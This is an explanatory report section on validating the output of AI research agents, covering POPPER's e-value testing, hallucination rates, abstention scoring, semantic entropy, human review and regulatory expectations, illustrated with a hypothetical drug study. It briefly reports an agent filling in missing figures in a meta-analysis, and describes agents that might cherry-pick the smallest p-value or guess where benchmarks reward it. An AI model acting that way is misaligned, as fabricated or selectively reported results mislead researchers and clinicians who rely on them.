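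### Combining several tests with e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses agents to test a hypothesis instead of judging how plausible it sounds. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their ideas. One agent designs a test, a model judge checks that the test is relevant, and another agent runs it in code. The agents can then use the result to design another test.

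Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect does not exist. In the quenorin study, this means the drug has no effect on survival, so comparable patients should die at the same rate with or without it in any hospital. The agents try to refute this prediction, and each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

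If an agent runs up to five independent tests of a useless drug and stops as soon as one gives a p-value below 0.05, it will report a false effect 23% of the time. POPPER avoids this by converting p-values into e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

POPPER multiplies the e-values together after each test. Let α be the highest acceptable rate of false positives. The agents reject the null hypothesis, and accept that there is an effect, as soon as

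e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ ≥ 1 ÷ α

For a limit of 5%, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. One simple way to convert a p-value is

e = 0.5 ÷ √p

Suppose the agents compare death rates in three new hospitals and get p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.0625.

| Hospital | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 12.5 |
| C | 0.0625 | 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 | 25 |

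The product of the e-values passes 20 after the third test, so the agents reject the null hypothesis. The result from hospital C would not be significant alone, but it still adds evidence. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, so a result that weak lowers the product.

If quenorin has no effect, the rule gives a false positive in at most 5% of studies. In that case, each new e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were, so the product also averages at most 1, even if the agents decide when to stop by looking at it. If more than 5% of such studies ended with a product of 20 or more, those studies alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

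This flexibility can make real effects harder to confirm, because with this conversion a single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test found no supporting evidence (p = 1), which cut the product to 0.5. The second raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth (p = 0.00047) brought the product to 30.78. These numbers fit only if the system treated the failed third test as p = 1, which halved the product. This is cautious because an agent can't gain by abandoning a test.

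### How an agent can break the guarantee

The limit on false positives holds only if every p-value is valid. In the quenorin study, code that miscounts time on the drug would make the drug look helpful in all three hospitals. The product could reach 25 even if the drug did nothing, because multiplying the results also multiplies the effect of the shared mistake. Huang and colleagues found that the most common cause of POPPER's failures was misinterpreting a p-value (35.9%). Tests the agent implemented wrongly accounted for another 8.6%, and hallucination for 0.8%.

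The agents must also choose each test before they see its result. Otherwise, an agent could try ten analyses and report only the smallest p-value. If there were no real effect and the analyses were independent, that p-value would fall below 0.05 about 40% of the time. To prevent this, POPPER shows the agent that designs the tests the names of tables and columns and the results of earlier tests, but not the data.

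Two gaps remain. The agent that runs the test does see the data and chooses a statistical method partly based on it. The theory also requires the model's training to be independent of the data, but a model trained on papers that used the same genetic databases may already be able to predict which tests will succeed.

Finally, each test must be relevant, meaning that its null hypothesis must be true whenever the main null hypothesis is. The null hypothesis "Quenorin does not lower blood sugar" fails this requirement, because a diabetes drug can lower blood sugar without affecting cancer survival. A test of blood sugar might give p = 0.0001, for an e-value of 50, which alone would pass the threshold and "confirm" that quenorin lengthens survival.

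POPPER's relevance judge is meant to block such tests, but it is somewhat lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of 90 proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human reviewers gave that rating to 77%.

### POPPER's error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of hypotheses. They measured how often it confirmed false hypotheses (the false positive rate) and how often it confirmed true ones (its power), allowing a false positive rate of 10%. DiscoveryBench covers hypotheses from six fields, and the other two sets concern which genes regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. Each cell gives the false positive rate, followed by the power.

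| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance judge | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| A general coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

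POPPER's false positive rate stayed close to the 10% limit on all three sets, although Huang and colleagues describe it as below the limit. Removing the relevance judge roughly quadrupled false positives on the interleukin-2 set. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, also did badly because it assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point. The general coding agent rarely made false claims about the immune signals, mostly because it confirmed almost no hypotheses.

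POPPER's error rate depends heavily on the model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it confirmed 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The mathematics was the same, but the agent evidently did not meet the conditions it requires. Nine computational biologists who did the same task had error rates and power similar to those of POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the group was too small to rule out a difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster than the biologists.

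These error rates may be too low for clinical data. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which removes every true relationship but also misleading ones, such as those that immortal time bias creates. The test therefore can't show how often biased records would lead the agents to accept a false hypothesis.

A low false positive rate also doesn't mean that most confirmed hypotheses are true. Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true. At the rates for interleukin-2, POPPER would confirm

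true hypotheses: 100 × 0.58 = 58

false hypotheses: 900 × 0.082 ≈ 74

More than half of the 132 confirmed hypotheses would be false. A stricter limit would help, as would a second test on new data or in a laboratory. It is also useful to record how many hypotheses the agents tested, including those that failed, because a reader who sees only the successes can't judge how many are likely to be false.

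### Hypotheses of no effect

Sometimes the correct hypothesis is that there is no effect. Bao and colleagues found that scientists predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and that every model made this prediction far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where scientists predicted no effect, none of the models did. Giving the models web search and more background material did not close the gap. One possible reason is that journals publish few negative results, so few appear in the models' training data.

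POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, so it can confirm an effect or leave the question open, but it cannot support a claim of no effect. To support such a claim about quenorin, the team would have to state in advance the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, then show that the data rule out a benefit that large. Bao and colleagues used this kind of test, called an equivalence test, to support their own findings of no difference.

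## When should the system withhold an answer, and what must people check?

A research system should withhold an answer when the probable harm from a mistake outweighs the benefit of being right. Many checks neither confirm nor refute a claim, so the system must often choose whether to publish the claim, mark it as undetermined or pass it to a person. Signals such as disagreement between repeated answers can expose many guesses, but they miss mistakes that a model makes every time. People therefore need to check the most important parts of a study even when the system assigns them high confidence.

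### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t, so t acts as a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be correct then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the system should abstain. If the answer is 95% likely to be correct, the expected score is 0.5, so the system should answer.

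Kalai and colleagues proposed scoring language models this way in September 2025. They would state the threshold in each question's instructions, just as some school and university entrance exams state their penalties for wrong answers. A model given the threshold can adapt to it. If the threshold isn't stated, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher depends on the penalty.

Most tests count only correct answers, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Wrong answers lose no points, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because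 guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from those tests.

Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for a general test because the harm depends on who uses the answer and for what. A research team does know how its answers will be used. In the quenorin report, a wrong hazard ratio for death could mislead doctors, so the team might demand 95% confidence or more. A suggestion for the next literature search needs much less confidence, because running the search will show whether the suggestion was useful.

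### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Rates vary widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these companies' models face much the same tests, so accuracy scoring alone can't explain the differences.

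A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. In the newest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy at 79%. It answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

The table compares four models under two penalties. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and gives the company's own net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The scores for a penalty of 9 and some of the other figures are rough calculations from the published percentages.

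| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 5% | 7% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |

Gemini 4 Argon ranks last with the small penalty and first with the large one, although it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The best model for a research system therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The comparison is a little unfair to the models that answered more often, because they might have abstained more if their instructions had said that a wrong answer would lose 9 points.

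The hallucination rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model. Gemini 4 Carbon now has a rate of 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort in October. A low rate is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a model can achieve one by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis keeps private. They cover business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. Each model answers every question once, without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In October the company dropped the questions that had become too easy, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower than on this test.

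This test measures recall of single facts. An agent that can look up a drug trial will make fewer recall mistakes, and it computes hazard ratios with code rather than recalling them. The rates are more relevant to what an agent might do when a search fails or a file won't open, but the test does not measure that directly.

### Signals that an answer may be a guess

To apply a threshold, a system needs an estimate of p. It can ask the model to rate its confidence, but the rating is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it rates at 90% are correct. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing behaviour instead, by stating different thresholds in the instructions and checking whether the model's errors fall as the threshold rises. At a 90% threshold, at least 90% of the answers it still gives should be correct.

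Software can also ask a model the same question several times, or ask related questions, and compare the answers. If the quenorin draft cites an unfamiliar trial, the software could ask the model in separate conversations who wrote the trial report. Different names each time would suggest that the model invented the trial. DeepSeek-V3 was similarly inconsistent when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

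Simple comparison of text fails when a model expresses one answer in different words. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2024 with semantic entropy. Software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. It then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what the earlier quenorin trial found. If five answers report longer survival, three report no difference and two report shorter survival, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten report longer survival, it is 0, however differently they phrase it.

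The eye-clinic study by Wu and colleagues shows how such a signal would perform on a biomedical analysis. Of the nine runs that wrote their own plans, seven produced the same wrong number of eyes and two produced the right one. The entropy of these counts is 0.53, compared with 2.20 if all nine had differed, so the signal would have given a mild warning at most.

Comparing the survival models would not have revealed another mistake in the same study. All eight completed runs that were given a plan wrongly included the injection count, so the entropy of that choice is zero.

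These tests all measure how confident and consistent a model's answers are, so they miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned from its training the false claim that quenorin is a form of insulin, it will state the claim with high confidence and repeat it in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

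This limits what filtering can achieve. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, of which 90 are true, six are unstable guesses and four are stable false beliefs. A filter removes five of the guesses, along with nine true claims that the model phrased inconsistently. Of the 86 claims left, five (6%) are false. Even a filter that caught all six guesses would leave the four false beliefs, and taking more samples wouldn't help. High entropy is a good reason to check or withhold a claim, but claims with low entropy still need to be checked against databases, papers and code.

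### How uncertainty disappears between agents

Agents can lose a warning even after a signal has correctly raised it. Suppose the search agent reports that two small studies found longer survival with quenorin and a third found no difference. The aggregator shortens this to "studies suggest longer survival", and the writing agent changes it to "quenorin lengthens survival". No agent added a new fact, but they removed the uncertainty, so the next agent has no reason to look for it.

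Separate thresholds for each agent are not enough, because errors accumulate. If a conclusion depends on three independent findings that each just meet a threshold of a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%.

The aggregator should therefore withhold the conclusion or present it as a hypothesis. It can do this only if it receives the probabilities along with the findings.

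A system can store uncertainty in its own field, as with the status of a hypothesis, and let later agents change it only by adding evidence. The field should also give the reason for the uncertainty, because the next step depends on it. Conflicting studies call for a closer reading, an empty search result may mean that nobody has studied the question, and a failed download only needs another attempt.

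The receiving software must accept "undetermined" as a valid entry. A system that stops whenever a value is missing protects against incomplete records, but it also gives an agent a reason to fill the gap. In the weight-gain meta-analysis, an agent filled in missing averages. With an option to record "figures unreadable", it could have reported the problem honestly, though it might still have filled them in.

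### What human reviewers catch

Claims that a system can't settle usually go to people, but people miss many errors too. In the PROVE test, biostatisticians who had at most an hour found 46.7% of the planted errors on average. Two such reviewers would together find about 72% if their misses were independent, but probably fewer in practice, because some errors are harder for everyone.

Reviewers' access to the underlying work matters as much as the time they have. The clinician in the eye study approved several narratives whose text showed no sign of the faulty analysis behind them. Journal reviewers have the same problem with invented references, and missed most of those in Zhao and colleagues' sample of preprints.

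Over-reliance is the tendency to accept a wrong output because a system produced it. The best evidence on the overall effect comes from the systematic reviews studied by Gartlehner and colleagues. In those reviews, people who checked data extracted by a model were faster and slightly more accurate than people who extracted the data themselves, so over-reliance did not cancel out the model's help in that task.

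Over-reliance may still have occurred. Reviewers could have accepted some wrong values while gaining more from the right ones, and the comparison would show only the net effect. To measure it directly, a team could plant wrong values and compare how many a person notices with and without the model's answer in view.

Reviewers can also write down what they expect before they see the agent's output, so that they have something to compare it with. For example, a statistician who has already written down the expected patient counts will notice if the agent's count is wrong.

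### Where review belongs

Reviewers should check the study as it proceeds rather than wait for the finished draft. A mistake in the plan affects every later number, and correcting it early avoids repeating the analysis.

| Stage | What a person checks in the quenorin study | Reason to check at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | The main outcome is death, not the tumour's return, and time on the drug starts at the first prescription. | Every agent works from the plan, so they will all repeat its mistakes. |
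| Patients included | The right patients remain after each exclusion. | The reviewer has not seen the results, so they can't influence the choice. |
| Main estimates | The code behind the hazard ratio matches the plan, and the report gives the correct unit and group. | These numbers go into the abstract and affect treatment. |
| Conclusions | The benefit is large enough to matter, and other explanations are unlikely. | The inference is in no output file, so software has little to compare it with. |

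One reviewer may not be enough. A cancer doctor can judge whether the exclusions make sense and whether a benefit matters to patients, but recognising some of the faults in the code takes statistical expertise.

Short human interventions can be enough if they come at the right point. A few brief comments fixed data-to-paper's faulty analysis of infections in healthcare workers. But the person who wrote them knew what to look for, and finding the faults took time as well.

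### Choosing which items to send

Nobody can check everything with equal care. In a report with 200 numerical results, an automatic checker would leave about 154 to people, and at three minutes each that is almost eight hours of work. A simple rule helps to set priorities. A review is worthwhile if

chance of error × cost of the error × share of errors a reviewer catches > cost of the review

Suppose an error in the main hazard ratio would waste 100 hours of later work, checking the number takes two hours, and a reviewer catches half of such errors. Checking saves time on average if the chance of error is above 2 ÷ (100 × 0.5) = 4%. No current agent is reliable enough on clinical data to get below 4%, so a person should always check this number. A wrong page number might waste half an hour, and checking it might take six minutes. With the same reviewer, that check saves time on average only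 if the chance of error is above 40%.

The orchestrator can use uncertainty signals to estimate the chance of error and send reviewers the least certain items first. It should include the evidence with each item, such as the conflicting passages or the different hazard ratios from repeated runs, because a reviewer who sees only "low confidence" has to start the search again.

Uncertainty signals would never flag an error that the system makes consistently, so the orchestrator should also send reviewers a random sample of the items classed as safe. If a reviewer checks 60 of these and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit for the error rate among all items classed as safe is about 5%. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, the limit is about 10%. Even one error deserves attention, because the same mistake may have affected other claims.

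### What regulators and journals expect

A hospital team that studies its own records for a journal article faces different rules from a company that uses the same analysis to seek drug approval. For companies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI that produces information for decisions about whether drugs are safe, effective and of good quality. It does not cover drug discovery, so it does not apply to an agent that only suggests quenorin as a candidate.

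According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the draft proposes a seven-step process for assessing whether a model's output is credible for a particular use. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. If an agent's hazard ratio were the main evidence that quenorin lengthens survival, both parts of the risk would be high. The company would then need much stronger evidence that the agent's output is credible than if the agent had only helped to find papers.

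These are recommendations. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the document as a draft, and even final FDA guidance does not normally bind companies. However, binding US regulations require secure, time-stamped audit trails for many of the underlying electronic records that drug companies must keep, whether a person or an agent changes them.

In September 2024, the European Medicines Agency adopted a reflection paper on AI, which is also not binding. The agency holds companies applying for approval responsible for ensuring that their models, data and processing steps are fit for purpose. It also warns that language models can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete, and expects companies to check model-generated text before submitting it.

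The most widely used standard for medical journals comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Since 2023 the committee has recommended that journals not list AI tools as authors and that they ask authors to disclose how they used them. If an agent analysed the data, the description belongs in the methods section. These are recommendations, but a journal can make them a condition of publication.

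These documents let the people who submit the work choose how to check it. None sets a maximum hallucination rate or requires a particular check, such as semantic entropy or a second program.

### Why the authors remain accountable

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contribution. This argument for keeping people responsible applies however well agents perform. He also rejects calling such tools "scientists". The people who use agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents did, and answer questions and concerns about the work from other scientists and the public.

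Overseeing the agents is the hardest of these at the scale of current systems. No author could check every line of code and every paper behind a single Kosmos run. It is still fair to hold authors responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of finding, because they chose to use the system and publish its conclusions, and they can publish less than it produced. A doctor who acts on a wrong hazard ratio also needs someone who can explain it, correct it and, if necessary, retract the paper.

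A team is accountable for what it claims, so it should vouch only for results its members have checked. If the quenorin team has checked the patient list, the survival code and the main hazard ratio, it can vouch for that result. If nobody has reviewed the agents' 30 subgroup analyses, the team should leave them out or label them as unreviewed. The team should also disclose which models and versions it used, what each agent did and which parts a person checked.
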